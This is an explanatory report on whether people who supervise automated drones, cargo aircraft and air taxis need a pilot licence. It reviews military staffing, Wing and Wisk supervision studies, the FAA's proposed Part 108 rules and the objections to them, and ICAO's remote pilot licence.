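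The Army had a similar arrangement when it began to fly a version of the Predator. Warrant officers handled takeoffs and landings, and enlisted "cruise" operators flew the rest of the mission. The manufacturer, General Atomics, later added automatic takeoff and landing, which allowed enlisted operators to fly the entire mission even though they still had no flight training.

A pilot landing a Predator by hand has to judge height and descent from a camera picture and correct for gusts they can't feel. Schreiber and colleagues' estimate of 150 to 200 flight hours concerns this skill. When an aircraft lands itself, the supervisor checks that the runway is clear, the wind is within limits and the guidance system is working, and orders a go-around if something is wrong. Someone very good at landing by hand could still be slow to notice a guidance fault.

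Flying experience would therefore probably help a remote supervisor less during normal landings than records from aircraft landed by hand suggest. Those records provide little evidence of how much it would help when the automation fails.

The Global Hawk is a better model for the supervised cargo flight, since it takes off and lands automatically and its pilot uses a keyboard and mouse. Its first enlisted pilots completed check rides in 2017 that covered checklists and emergencies (Viglianco, 2017, *Enlisted pilots complete check ride*). However, they had all been through the light-aircraft course. The Gray Eagle also lands automatically, and its operators needn't have flown, so it is the most relevant military example for the sceptics, even though it flies in restricted airspace.

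Air Force training has also moved towards the kind of work supervisors do. Instructors added moving maps and chat messages to a flight simulator for students to monitor and answer. One instructor told the U.S. Air Force that cross-checking and task management were "a big portion" of drone training.

### Why accident rates can't isolate the licence

Air Force generals cited the Army's crashes as a reason to use pilots, but Pagan and colleagues later cited the Predator's human-factors mishaps as a sign that pilots may be the wrong people for the job.

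In the research that Pagan and colleagues cite, Predator mishaps involved instruments, missing sensory feedback and attention fixed on one thing, while Shadow mishaps involved written procedures, training, overconfidence and poor crew coordination. Some of these problems have more to do with the control station or the unit than with the operator's flying background.

Comparing accident rates between services can mislead if their aircraft differ. Suppose one service uses pilots, who cause two accidents per 100,000 flight hours apart from landings, and another uses non-pilots, who cause four. The pilots land their aircraft by hand, which adds six accidents, while the non-pilots' aircraft land automatically, which adds one. The pilots then have eight accidents and the non-pilots five, even though the pilots cause half as many accidents in the work both groups do.

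### What official evaluations measured

Government reviews have mostly dealt with the shortage of drone pilots. In 2014, the GAO urged the Air Force to evaluate other groups of people for the job, but the Air Force said it would not use enlisted personnel, according to ExecutiveGov. The following year, the Secretary of the Air Force decided to let enlisted personnel fly the Global Hawk. The GAO later found that neither the Air Force nor the Army had evaluated whether a different mix of military, civilian and contract staff could fly their drones. RAND's *Building a Healthy MQ-1/9 RPA Pilot Community* developed a model for planning careers and staffing. When the GAO compared drone pilots with and without crewed-aircraft experience in 2020, it measured how many accepted a bonus to stay.

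Comparing operators' performance would first require an agreed standard. Matwick cites a 2016 review by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which found no widely accepted view of what a newly qualified Air Force drone pilot should be able to do. Squadrons used conferences to decide what to teach, without the formal analysis of training needs that Air Force procedures required.

The Army could run a much better test with the students it already has. Its Gray Eagle school was training 360 people a year in 2017. The Army could randomly choose half of a year's students to fly a light aircraft for 39 hours before the course, at a cost of about $1.8 million by Matwick's figures. All the students would take the same course on the same aircraft, and examiners would not know which students had flown the light aircraft. With 180 people in each group, the Army would have an 80% chance of detecting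 a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between the groups' average scores.

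## Fleet simulations and drone delivery operations

Drone delivery companies already employ people whose work resembles a remote supervisor's. The companies' drones share civilian airspace with other traffic, unlike the Army's Gray Eagles, and land themselves, unlike the Air Force's early Predators. Researchers have tested some of these employees in a delivery company's simulator. Other researchers have simulated one person supervising several larger aircraft.

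### Six Wing supervisors and up to 96 drones

Wing, a drone delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has software that assigns each order to a drone, which then makes the delivery automatically. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Wing's supervisors, whom the company calls pilots in command (PICs), do worse as the fleet they watch grows. The researchers, from Oregon State University, expected the number of drones to make no difference.

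Seven Wing employees took part, but the team excluded one because the simulator was set up incorrectly. The other six were men aged 28 to 45 who had been in the job for between one month and four and a half years. All had Wing's training and the Part 107 remote pilot certificate. Three also held a crewed-aircraft licence, with an average of 235 flight hours.

Each person supervised a simulated fleet over the Dallas–Fort Worth area for 60 minutes, took a break of at least an hour and a half, and then supervised a larger fleet for another 60 minutes. One screen showed the drones and a weather report, and the other showed nearby crewed aircraft and a chat window. In the first session, half the participants had drones flying from 10 "nests", or bases, and half had drones flying from 24. In the second session, everyone had 24 nests.

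Each session had six ten-minute blocks, always in the same order. The first, third and fifth were routine. One crewed aircraft approached the delivery area in the second block, and two did in the fourth. The weather turned bad in the sixth. A supervisor could stop further drones from departing, which Wing calls pausing the system. Wing's supervisors can also order drones to land immediately, but they rarely do, and the researchers left that command out.

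Participants wore sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. An algorithm turned these signals into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 20 to 59 counting as normal. To test awareness, the researchers asked three questions in each block: which nearby aircraft was flying most erratically, and whether the participant expected to change the system's status or its ability to operate in the next few minutes.

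| Session | People | Average drones in flight | Measured workload | Workload predicted by a model | Awareness answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 nests | 3 | 27 | 28.5 | 77.8 | 92.6% |
| First, 24 nests | 3 | 31 | 29.4 | 77.8 | 92.6% |
| Second, 24 nests | 6 | 76 | 29.2 | 91.8 | 96.3% |

Measured workload hardly changed when the number of drones more than doubled, and nobody came near overload. One approaching aircraft raised workload slightly, by about the same amount for small and large fleets. With two approaching aircraft, a larger fleet added a little more workload towards the end of the block.

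The model in the table predicted overload even for the smaller fleets. It assumes that workload *w* grows with the logarithm of the number of drones *n*, because people can scan a display efficiently:

*w* = *a*(1 + 0.5 ln *n*)

Here *a* is the workload of monitoring one drone. Going from 29 drones to 76 raises *w* by only about 18%, so the model was roughly right that fleet size matters little but badly wrong about how hard the job is. Adams and colleagues attribute this error to the modelling tool. The participants' ratings support that explanation, averaging 18 in the second session on a scale where the lowest possible score was 14.

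### The weather change that most of them missed

The awareness scores are less impressive than they look because the correct answer to most questions was "no", and in four of the six blocks, naming any visible aircraft counted as correct. Someone who always answered "no" and named an aircraft at random would have got at least 14 of the 18 questions right (78%) without noticing any events.

Supervisors were supposed to pause the system for the rest of the session after the weather report changed. The crewed aircraft were supposed to stay outside the limits that would require a pause, so the right response was only to watch them.

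In the first session, four of the six participants had not responded properly to the change when the researchers asked about it more than two minutes later. Three of those four still had not done so nearly six minutes after the change. Since only three participants had no crewed-aircraft licence, at least one of the four must have been a licensed pilot. The study does not break down its results by licence, so the other three could have come from either group.

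The display was probably partly to blame. The weather report was a line of coded text on a slide, and in the researchers' example, the wind rose from 12 to 22 knots while most of the line stayed the same. The experiment left out Wing's usual weather tools because the researchers couldn't make them show false conditions. The researchers also told only the later participants roughly when to expect an update. Nearly everyone did better in the second session, after they had already been through one weather change.

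Time on watch may have mattered too. The bad weather always arrived after about 52 minutes, so the experiment can't separate the effects of declining vigilance and the difficulty of reading the report. With workload scores around 29, these supervisors were closer to having too little to do than too much, the situation Bainbridge worried about. An audible alert might help, as sound seemed to in Williams's experiment.

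One participant also failed in both sessions to identify the approaching aircraft during the double encounter. It would be useful to know whether he had a crewed-aircraft licence, although groups of three are too small to show much.

### Why 76 drones can be easier than four

Adams and colleagues write that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that supervising more drones makes people perform worse. That claim is too strong, because all participants supervised the larger fleet second, when practice could have offset some of the extra difficulty. Participants also never had to handle a drone fault.

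The finding makes sense for routine supervision, though. Participants spent 57% of their recorded viewing time on the display of crewed aircraft and 19% on Wing's own interface. Their main task was to watch the airspace, and adding 50 drones doesn't increase the number of crewed aircraft there.

The team planned a second phase to vary conditions that it did expect to affect performance, such as the size of the area and the density of drones in it. No results from that phase appear to be public. Julie Adams was still presenting the first phase in July 2025, according to the *Meeting Summary* (2025) of the m:N Working Group, which studies how a few people can manage many aircraft. Oregon State University's *Aiming for Safer Skies through UAS research*, published that October, also describes only the first phase.

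Adams also told the working group that communication mattered more than fleet size, but Wing's supervisors had almost nobody to talk to in the simulator. They monitored the chat window but had no duties there, and they did not speak to staff at the nests, which they would do in their normal work.

Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a wildfire simulation by the same laboratory in which each participant supervised four large aircraft carrying water or fire retardant from an airport without a control tower. An "air boss" gave instructions by radio, and the participant had to acknowledge each one while listening to other pilots and keeping the aircraft clear of traffic. Participants managed four aircraft even in complex situations, but did worse when they had to avoid other traffic, especially if two aircraft approached at once from far apart. All the participants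 were certified pilots, though the university does not specify which certificate they held.

The supervisor of the cargo Caravan has more in common with these participants than with Wing's supervisors. The licensing test for that job should therefore check whether applicants can handle the radio and a traffic conflict at the same time, since success with 76 delivery drones is poor evidence that they can.

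Researchers at NASA's Langley centre and the Florida Institute of Technology reached a similar view of fleet size by asking operators. They simulated one person monitoring several aircraft and showed operators still pictures of a display for ten. Aerospace America reported in January 2026 that the operators worried about the amount of information, and that the researchers believed going from four aircraft to ten would "fundamentally change the task". A consultant who attended their presentation took four as a practical limit, but Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the number depends on what the operator has to do.

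Politowicz had also told the m:N Working Group that Langley intends for the supervisor to hand an "unhealthy" aircraft to a colleague, who can then concentrate on it. If delivery or cargo companies did the same, only the colleague might need a pilot's training, although the first supervisor would still have to notice that something was wrong.

### One supervisor and three air taxis

In July 2026, Wisk announced that it and NASA had simulated one supervisor managing three aircraft in controlled airspace. Over four days, Wisk's supervisors in Mountain View, California, worked with air traffic controllers in a control tower simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The aircraft followed fixed instrument routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 40 miles apart.

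The controllers spoke to the supervisors directly and used existing tools and procedures, so the simulation is closer to the Caravan example than the Wing study is. Annie Cheng of Wisk told Brinkmann that the emergencies included a missed approach followed by a landing at another airport, and that a supervisor sometimes had more than one emergency at a time.

According to Wisk (2026), the teams measured how quickly supervisors answered controllers and completed tasks, how aware they were of the situation, and how heavy their workload was. The teams measured workload with two established questionnaires, NASA's Task Load Index and the Bedford scale, which asks people how much spare capacity they have. These are sensible measures, but Wisk published no results from any of them. It also declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated.

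Wisk nevertheless says the exercise "substantiates the feasibility" of one supervisor for three aircraft, without providing data to support that conclusion. Readers can't check how long a supervisor with two emergencies kept a controller waiting, or whether anyone lost track of the third aircraft. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* notes that the company has given no date for trying the arrangement in flight.

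Wisk hasn't said what licences or flying experience its supervisors had. Brinkmann calls the supervisor a "technician" and Cheng calls the same person a pilot, so the job titles don't settle the question. If the supervisors were all experienced commercial pilots, the simulation provides no evidence about how anyone else would perform. It could be the best evidence yet that supervisors don't need to be licensed pilots if none of them had ever flown and the unpublished numbers are good.

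### Who supervises deliveries now

By default, US rules require a delivery drone's remote pilot to hold a commercial pilot certificate. This requirement comes from Part 135, the rules for charter airlines and other small air carriers, which also apply to companies that deliver other people's goods by drone. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts seven drone operators with Part 135 approval.

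In April 2021 the FAA made an exception for UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone subsidiary, allowing it to use remote pilots without commercial certificates. AIN (2021) called this a potentially significant precedent for an industry that expected to grow faster than it could recruit qualified staff. Another FAA decision on the UPS exemption describes a plan to move the pilots from the delivery sites to a centre in Kentucky, from which they would conduct flights in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio.

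The exception is even broader in farming. Remote pilots who spray crops with drones of any weight need only a Part 107 certificate where the rules would otherwise require a private or commercial pilot certificate.

Wing's six participants, half of whom had no crewed-aircraft licence, fit this pattern. In 2019 Wing also asked for relief from the Part 135 training rules so that it could train its pilots in command and other staff in its own way (FAA, *Petition for Exemption*). The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) lets Wing fly under Part 107 beyond the remote pilot's sight.

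Applicants for the Part 107 certificate need no documented training before the knowledge test, according to the FAA's *Section 5. UAS Pilot Testing, Certification and Responsibilities*. Most of what a delivery supervisor knows about the job must therefore come from the employer, even though the government issues the certificate.

Zipline, which delivers medical supplies and consumer goods, has gone furthest in having one person supervise many aircraft. NASA (2024) cites a 2021 paper by Lachter and colleagues that puts the ratio at one operator to 24 aircraft. NASA also reports that a few people manage many Zipline aircraft in Arkansas, Japan, Ghana and Rwanda. Neither account gives the operators' qualifications, which may differ between countries. In a presentation for the International Civil Aviation Organization, Zipline (2026) asked regulators for flexibility on "human roles and supervision".

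### What a record without accidents can show

At companies like Wing and UPS, people without a crewed-aircraft licence routinely supervise drones, and in the Wing study they did so without becoming overloaded. These operations are good evidence against the strictest claim for licensing, that only people with such a licence can do the work.

A regulator needs to compare licensed pilots with other supervisors to know whether the pilots would do the job more safely. In a briefing on research into multiple drones, the FAA (2021) asked how one pilot controlling several aircraft differs from a technician monitoring automated ones. ASSURE, which did the research, found that earlier studies had mostly dealt with surveillance and search missions, so they offered little help with deliveries. The Wing evaluation grew out of that project, but it had no group of technicians to compare with pilots. The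 Wisk simulation had no announced comparison group either.

In these studies and approvals, nobody attributes an accident or near miss to a supervisor's flight training or lack of it. That is only weak evidence that training makes no difference, because the researchers and officials weren't investigating accidents. To make that link, an investigator would have to establish what the supervisor could see, which commands would still have worked, and whether a pilot would have chosen differently. A licence would make no difference, for example, if a drone's software steered it into a crane two seconds after the first warning.

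The number of safe deliveries is a poor measure of supervisors' performance because nearly all deliveries would have gone just as well without a supervisor. It is more useful to count how often supervisors had to step in and how often that went wrong, although the serious cases may be too rare to have occurred yet.

Suppose a fault that demands good judgement arises once in 50,000 deliveries, and that licensed pilots mishandle 5% of these faults while other supervisors mishandle 20%. Over 500,000 deliveries, a company could expect about ten such faults. If all its supervisors were pilots, it would have a 60% chance of mishandling none of them. Without pilots, the chance would be 11%. Exactly one mishandled fault would be about equally likely with pilots (32%) or without them (27%).

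Simulators can produce faults on demand, but only faults that someone thought to include. The Wing evaluation covered 12 hours of supervision in total, and no drone failed or lost its link.

Companies whose supervisors include both licensed pilots and non-pilots could learn more from their own logs. Wing, for example, could record how long supervisors take to pause departures when the weather worsens or a helicopter comes too near, then compare those who hold a crewed-aircraft licence with those who don't. Within a year or so it might have hundreds of responses, though repeated responses from a few people are less informative than single responses from many. The comparison still couldn't show whether any difference came from pilot training or from the kind of people who become pilots, but it would be the first to use working supervisors.

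## The US proposal to require no pilot certificate for low-altitude drones

The FAA has so far used individual exemptions or waivers to let delivery companies employ supervisors without commercial pilot certificates. On 7 August 2025, the FAA (2025) published a proposal in the Federal Register to replace most of those approvals with general rules, known as Part 108, for drone flights beyond visual line of sight at or below 400 feet. The people overseeing the drones would not need a pilot certificate, not even the Part 107 certificate for small drones.

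### The certificate that supervisors would no longer need

The Part 107 certificate was itself a relaxation of pilot licensing. According to FLYING's *FAA Takes First Crack at Drone Regulations*, the FAA first proposed that operators of small drones be at least 17, pass a knowledge exam and hold an "operator certificate", but not a pilot licence. The final rule of 2016 lowered the age to 16 and renamed the certificate a remote pilot certificate. It kept the knowledge exam, with the state rather than an employer deciding who passes.

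Part 107 also makes one person responsible for each flight. DRONELIFE notes that this applies even when the pilot is flying for a company, and that waivers for a company's operations had to be in an individual's name. This made sense when a drone stayed within sight of someone holding the controls, but it creates a lot of paperwork for BVLOS flights. The training company Pilot Institute cites a pipeline operator with 20 waivers. Airspace Link, a drone software company, told FLYING for *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* that only about 240 operators had permission for BVLOS flights.

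In March 2022, an FAA advisory committee on BVLOS rules recommended building on the individual certificate. Remote pilots would be able to add a BVLOS rating by passing a knowledge test on the extra subjects, with practical training suited to the kind of operation. Simpler flights, such as those close to a structure, would come under an expanded Part 107. Companies running larger commercial operations would also need an operating certificate. While reviewing these recommendations, the FAA also considered allowing more BVLOS flights by exemption, according to its *UAS Beyond Visual Line-of-Sight Operations*.

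The committee wanted both the person and the larger company to qualify. In 2025 the FAA kept the company's qualification and dropped the person's.

### The operations supervisor and the flight coordinator

Part 108 would divide a remote pilot's responsibilities between two jobs. One is the operations supervisor, who would have final authority over the safety and security of all the company's flights. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the supervisor would make sure that flights follow the rules and stay within the aircraft's limits, and that all staff are properly trained. The job resembles that of a chief pilot or head of operations, and the supervisor would not need to watch any particular drone.

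The flight coordinator, who is the remote supervisor discussed in earlier sections, would have tactical oversight of the drones in flight and a duty to intervene if safety requires it. One coordinator could oversee several drones. The FAA would assess plans for flying multiple drones case by case, and Pilot Institute adds that manufacturers would have to state in their manuals how many aircraft one coordinator may handle.

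The company decides whether its operations supervisor has enough training, experience or expertise, and that supervisor is responsible for training the flight coordinators. The only fixed amount of initial practice in Pilot Institute's summary is five hours operating the particular make and model, supervised by a qualified coordinator or the operations supervisor. To stay current, a coordinator needs five hours on the aircraft every 12 calendar months.

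Five hours of training is enough to learn the controls but may not include a single problem. Suppose one flight hour in 500 involves a fault or conflict that requires a human decision. A trainee who supervises one drone for five hours has about a 1% chance of encountering one. Supervising 20 drones at a time for five hours adds up to 100 flight hours and raises the chance to about 18%. Bainbridge's argument about rare interventions implies that a company will need a simulator or deliberately introduced faults if it wants its coordinators to have handled a lost link before they work alone.

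The company would also have to know the airspace and flight restrictions along each route, check official notices and deal with hazards. The Part 107 exam covers these subjects, but nobody outside the company would test the flight coordinator on them. Autonomy Global's *FAA's Proposed Part 108 Rule* describes the result as recurrent training organised by role and run by the operator.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) would still conduct a security threat assessment of each operations supervisor and flight coordinator. The assessment may include a watchlist check, an immigration check and a criminal records check based on fingerprints. But no agency would test whether these people can, for example, read a weather report.

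The proposal would also limit working hours to 14 a day and 50 a week, and require ten hours of continuous rest in every 24 and a day off each week. These limits address fatigue but do little about the vigilance decrement, which can set in long before a shift ends.

### Permits and operating certificates

A company could get approval through a permit or an operating certificate. The operating certificate belongs to the company and is not a qualification for its staff. The table combines the FAA's fact sheet with Pilot Institute's summary.

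| | Permit | Operating certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Lower-risk flights with a limited fleet | Higher-risk flights because of size, weight, speed or fleet |
| Parcel delivery | Up to 100 drones of up to 55 pounds | Drones of up to 110 pounds |
| Crop spraying | Up to 10 drones of up to 1,320 pounds, more than a mile from any group of 10 people | Drones of up to 1,320 pounds, with flights nearer to people allowed |
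| Within half a mile of 100 people or more | No | Yes, with extra safeguards |
| FAA review | Quick | Thorough, with closer oversight afterwards |
| Safety management system | No | Yes |
| Company training programme | Only for some types of operation | Yes |
| Pilot certificate for supervisors | No | No |

A safety management system is a documented process for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the measures work. Together with the training programme, it is the FAA's main substitute for testing individuals. But the agency would require them only for operating certificates. A delivery company with a permit could have 100 drones in its fleet, and its flight coordinators might have neither taken a government exam nor completed a training programme that the FAA had reviewed. The lighter drones and the limits on flying near crowds reduce the harm a mistake could do but don't make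 one less likely.

The upper weight limit of 1,320 pounds is also higher than one might expect for a drone. For years, it was the US limit for light-sport aeroplanes, whose pilots need a certificate even to fly alone over empty fields. The cargo Caravan is much heavier and flies far above 400 feet, so Part 108 would not cover it.

### The FAA's reasoning

The FAA begins its explanation by stating that as drones become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" (preamble to the proposal, quoted by the drone news site DroneXL, 2025). The FAA adds that the industry has come to rely on technology instead of human intervention, partly because drones "do not carry a responsible person" who could control the flight from on board.

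The case for dropping the certificate assumes that the controls are simple, the aircraft can fly safely on its own, and the company is responsible for what happens.

The proposal supports the premise about controls fairly well. Flight coordinators would use what the FAA calls simplified user interaction. According to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), they would give high-level commands to automated systems rather than steer. The aircraft would have to remain stable by itself in both normal and abnormal conditions, so a coordinator would not need skill in handling it.

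However, supervisors can face difficult decisions even when the controls are simple. Several of Williams's non-pilots left a heading error uncorrected, although a few clicks would have fixed it. Most of Wing's supervisors, including at least one licensed pilot, at first failed to respond properly to bad weather. Neither result proves that certificates work, but both are reasons not to infer that the job needs no test just because the interface is easy to use.

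Autonomy is a weaker premise because the FAA doesn't assume that the aircraft can cope with everything. If it did, it would have no reason to give a flight coordinator a duty to intervene. Drones would have to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position, but only drones flying over the most crowded areas would need to automatically avoid aircraft that don't. Elsewhere, the drone and a coordinator many miles away may both be unaware of a nearby aircraft that isn't broadcasting. A pilot certificate wouldn't help the coordinator see that aircraft, so the problem calls for better sensors or different right-of-way rules.

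The remark that nobody responsible is on board explains why a drone needs reliable automation, but not why the responsible person on the ground should go untested. The FAA would have a stronger argument if it cited the consequences of an accident, since nobody is aboard to be hurt, the flights are low, and most of the aircraft are light.

The quoted passage describes an industry trend and cites no experiment on how people without certificates handle failures. Research done for the FAA would not have settled the matter, since the reviews by Torrence and colleagues and by ASSURE both left questions about experience and training open. None of the studies described so far has tested whether passing the Part 107 exam makes someone a better supervisor.

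The premise about responsibility holds best for large companies. An operator making a million deliveries a year produces enough reports of malfunctions and unplanned landings for the FAA to notice poor training. A survey firm with two drones might go years without an incident even if it trains people badly, so the FAA would learn very little from its record.

The premise that a company takes over responsibility for training does not hold for hobbyists, because the flyer and the operator are the same person. Hobbyists could get a permit for one drone of up to 55 pounds and fly it as far as 10 nautical miles away. According to Pilot Institute, they would need neither an operations supervisor nor the five hours of experience. The permit is like an individual licence in that the FAA issues it to a person, but it requires no test.

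### Objections and replies

By January 2026 the FAA had logged more than a million comments on the proposal. US law requires the agency to answer the significant ones when it issues a final rule, so for now readers have to look for its answers in the proposal itself.

Pilot groups made the most direct objection to the staffing rules. According to FLYING, groups including the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest US pilots' union, and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents mostly private pilots, oppose the relaxed training and oversight. They believe the FAA has favoured the drone industry and increased the risk to everyone else. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the trade association AUVSI, instead supports making the authorisation holder responsible, with FAA oversight as a backstop. That answer is reasonable where the FAA reviews the company's training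 in advance, but less convincing for permits.

Much of the pilots' opposition concerns the risk of collisions, which no staffing rule would fix. Under the FAA's proposal, drones would yield to any crewed aircraft broadcasting its position by ADS-B, the standard aviation system for this. But below 400 feet and away from airports and the busiest areas, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whatever equipment they carry.

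The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2025) objected on different grounds. It argued that Part 108 conflicts with existing flight rules, including those for charter airlines, and that the FAA acknowledged part of this conflict but didn't resolve it. It also asked for small, portable devices that would make every aircraft electronically visible, which would help a flight coordinator more than a pilot certificate would.

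Drone operators disagree about who should be in control. Many fly BVLOS by hand under waivers, and DLA Piper reports that they warn the proposal would ground these flights and remove human intervention as a safety backstop. A counter-proposal published by DroneXL (2025) would keep "a pilot in the loop" for low-risk work such as farming and inspections near structures, and add a BVLOS rating to the Part 107 certificate. That is close to what the committee recommended in 2022.

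Supporters of the FAA's approach reply that one pilot per drone can't work at scale. Commercial UAV News calls it a bottleneck for large delivery networks and automated inspections. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also welcomes the emphasis on automation, though it wants other parts of the rule changed. Both sides could be right about their own operations, since one person can fly a single drone by hand to inspect a bridge but can't fly 50 delivery drones that way.

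The training company Drone U takes a middle position in *Part 108*. It prefers approving organisations to certifying individual pilots, but wants pilots or supervisors to keep a manual override for when systems degrade. These requests are hard to reconcile. The FAA can leave out a test of flying skill because flight coordinators can't fly the aircraft. If they could take over manually, they would do so rarely and in the worst conditions, and five hours of mostly automatic flight would prepare them poorly. An override would therefore strengthen the case for a practical test.

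Small operators and public safety agencies objected to the proposal's burden. A self-employed surveyor can now start work after passing an exam, as long as they keep the drone in sight. To fly farther under Part 108, they would need a company authorisation, an operations manual and someone designated as operations supervisor. The FAA's answer is the permit, which it says it could issue promptly, but Pilot Institute notes that applicants would have to apply at least 120 days ahead. Dropping the personal certificate may therefore make it harder to work alone, even though it makes hiring easier for large companies.

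A former licensed flight dispatcher argues in Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* for holding people who make operational decisions to a higher standard of accountability. Dispatchers are an awkward precedent for the FAA's proposal because the agency tests and certificates them individually even though they do not fly the aircraft. The best reply is that a dispatcher's mistake can endanger an airliner full of passengers rather than a small drone carrying a parcel.

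### What an individual certificate adds

A government exam sets a minimum that doesn't depend on who is hiring. An outside examiner, unlike a company short of staff, has no reason to pass a weak trainee. The existing Part 107 exam is a modest safeguard, though, since it tests knowledge and not the ability to supervise.

A record that follows a person from job to job may matter more. A flight coordinator might repeatedly ignore link warnings, lose a drone, be dismissed, and apply to a competitor. If he held a personal certificate, the FAA could suspend or revoke it, and the competitor would find out when it asked to see the certificate. Under Part 108, his former employer would have to record who was assigned to each flight and what training they had received, but those records would stay with the company. The competitor would depend on a reference, which a former employer worried about being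 sued might keep short.

Suspending a coordinator's certificate also lets the FAA match the penalty to the fault. Suspending a company's authorisation because of one careless coordinator could stop thousands of deliveries, so the agency might hesitate to do it. A certificate can also protect its holder. A coordinator told to keep flying in bad weather can reply that doing so would put their certificate at risk, and losing a certificate is worse than losing one job.

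Holding the company accountable also has advantages, because the company decides how many drones each person watches, how long shifts last and whether the weather display is readable. If a coordinator misses a warning in the thirteenth hour of a shift, punishing the coordinator does not change the schedule. Part 107 places responsibility on the individual, which makes it easier for a company to treat such a failure as one pilot's mistake.

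The FAA could combine the two approaches without requiring anyone to learn to fly. Since the TSA would vet flight coordinators by name anyway, the FAA could keep a register of them and bar those who had been seriously negligent. This would restore the portable record and the sanction at little cost. A knowledge exam would add an outside check on the basics. Testing judgement would cost much more because it would require a simulator, an examiner and perhaps a different test for each system.

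### Where the rule stands

The FAA has not published a final rule. Congress gave it until September 2024 to publish a proposal and 16 months from publication to finish the rule. The agency published the proposal almost 11 months late, which moved the final deadline to 7 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). It missed that deadline too, and on 8 December the rule was still at the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which had been reviewing it since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). AUVSI called for immediate publication, while AOPA had asked for a revised proposal first.

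The FAA may still change the staffing rules, as it changed the minimum age before issuing Part 107, but it has given little sign that it will. When the FAA reopened the comment period for *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* in January 2026, it asked for more views on electronic visibility and right of way, not on who should supervise the drones. Until a final rule takes effect, companies still need waivers or exemptions for BVLOS deliveries, and the pilot certification rules apply to their supervisors unless the FAA has excused them.

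## Licence rules for larger uncrewed aircraft and air taxis

Part 108 would not cover the cargo Caravan or passenger air taxis. The Caravan weighs about 8,000 pounds fully loaded and would fly among airliners under instrument flight rules. The best argument for dropping the pilot certificate is that a light drone flying low can do only limited harm, and that isn't true of these aircraft.

A loaded Caravan at 160 knots has roughly a thousand times the kinetic energy of a 55-pound drone at 60 knots. It also needs a runway, or at least a long open field, while a delivery drone can land almost anywhere. Under instrument rules, controllers keep aircraft apart by assigning routes and altitudes. A supervisor who enters the wrong altitude could put the Caravan in the path of an airliner with 150 people aboard.

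None of this is evidence that pilots make better supervisors. The experiments by Williams and by Wheatcroft and colleagues are as relevant to heavy aircraft as to light ones. But a wrong decision does more harm when the aircraft is heavy or has passengers, so a regulator can reasonably want better evidence before dropping a licence requirement for air taxis than before dropping one for parcel drones.

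### What US law requires

Under US law, the pilot in command has final authority over a flight and is directly responsible for it, whether or not they are on board. Outside Part 107, federal rules generally require the pilot in command to hold a pilot certificate with ratings that match the aircraft. The FAA has no remote pilot certificate for heavier aircraft, so their remote pilots need a crewed-aircraft licence by default.

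Commercial flights have stricter requirements. The Caravan's operator would normally come under Part 135, as drone delivery companies do. Section 135.243 requires the pilot in command of an instrument flight to have a commercial certificate, an instrument rating and at least 1,200 flight hours, nearly five times what the commercial certificate requires. The total must include 500 hours of cross-country flying, 100 at night and 75 of actual or simulated instrument flying.

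Most air taxis are powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and then fly on wings. According to the FAA's *Advanced Air Mobility*, the agency has finished updating its rules so that these aircraft can operate in US airspace. The updated rules require pilots to hold a separate rating for each type of powered-lift aircraft. The FAA wrote them for aircraft with a pilot on board. Wisk's air taxi has no cockpit, so nobody could earn the rating by flying it by hand. Wisk will therefore need an exemption or new rules, even if all its supervisors are experienced pilots.

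### The international remote pilot licence

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for international flights, has created a remote pilot licence that does not require flying on board an aircraft. The FAA's *Model Civil Aviation Regulations* (2022), which is a template for other countries and not US law, reproduces the licence's terms.

Applicants for a remote pilot licence must be at least 18 and hold either a Class 1 medical certificate, which is ICAO's class for professional pilots, or a Class 3, which is its class for air traffic controllers.

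Applicants must know most of what an instrument-rated pilot learns, such as air law, weather, navigation, flight planning, radio procedure and the causes and effects of icing. They must also understand the ground station, the command link and what to do when it fails, detect-and-avoid systems, and how to hand an aircraft over to another crew. The experience requirements for crewed-aircraft licences do not cover this second group of subjects.

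Training is competency-based, so applicants qualify by showing they can do the job to a set standard. The model regulations set no minimum number of hours for the remote licence, although they set one for the crewed instrument rating.

Remote pilot applicants must complete an approved course that includes instruction on the aircraft and its ground station. The instructor must ensure they have experience of every phase of flight, including emergencies, instrument operations and recovery from upsets (unintended extreme attitudes or speeds). In the practical test, applicants must demonstrate all the competencies needed to command the aircraft. If the aircraft has more than one engine, they must also show that they can operate it under instrument rules with reduced power.

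The licence carries ratings for particular aircraft and their ground stations, which helps account for differences between companies' stations. A country can also limit a rating to the cruise phase, much as the US Army once limited its enlisted operators.

ICAO's remote pilot licence suits a pilot flying one aircraft better than a fleet supervisor. Its list of required knowledge doesn't include dividing attention among several aircraft. Upset recovery is hard to test at a control station that accepts only commands such as "divert" or "land". National authorities approve the competencies for each kind of operation, so they could replace the manual recovery test with one of whether the applicant recognises the upset and chooses the right command.

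The licence standards began to apply in November 2022, before the other standards that international flights need. According to the model regulations, ICAO's standards for certifying the aircraft would be in place from 26 November 2026. In April 2024 ICAO announced that it had also adopted rules for certifying operators, which completed its three main requirements: a licensed remote pilot, an airworthy aircraft and a certified operator.

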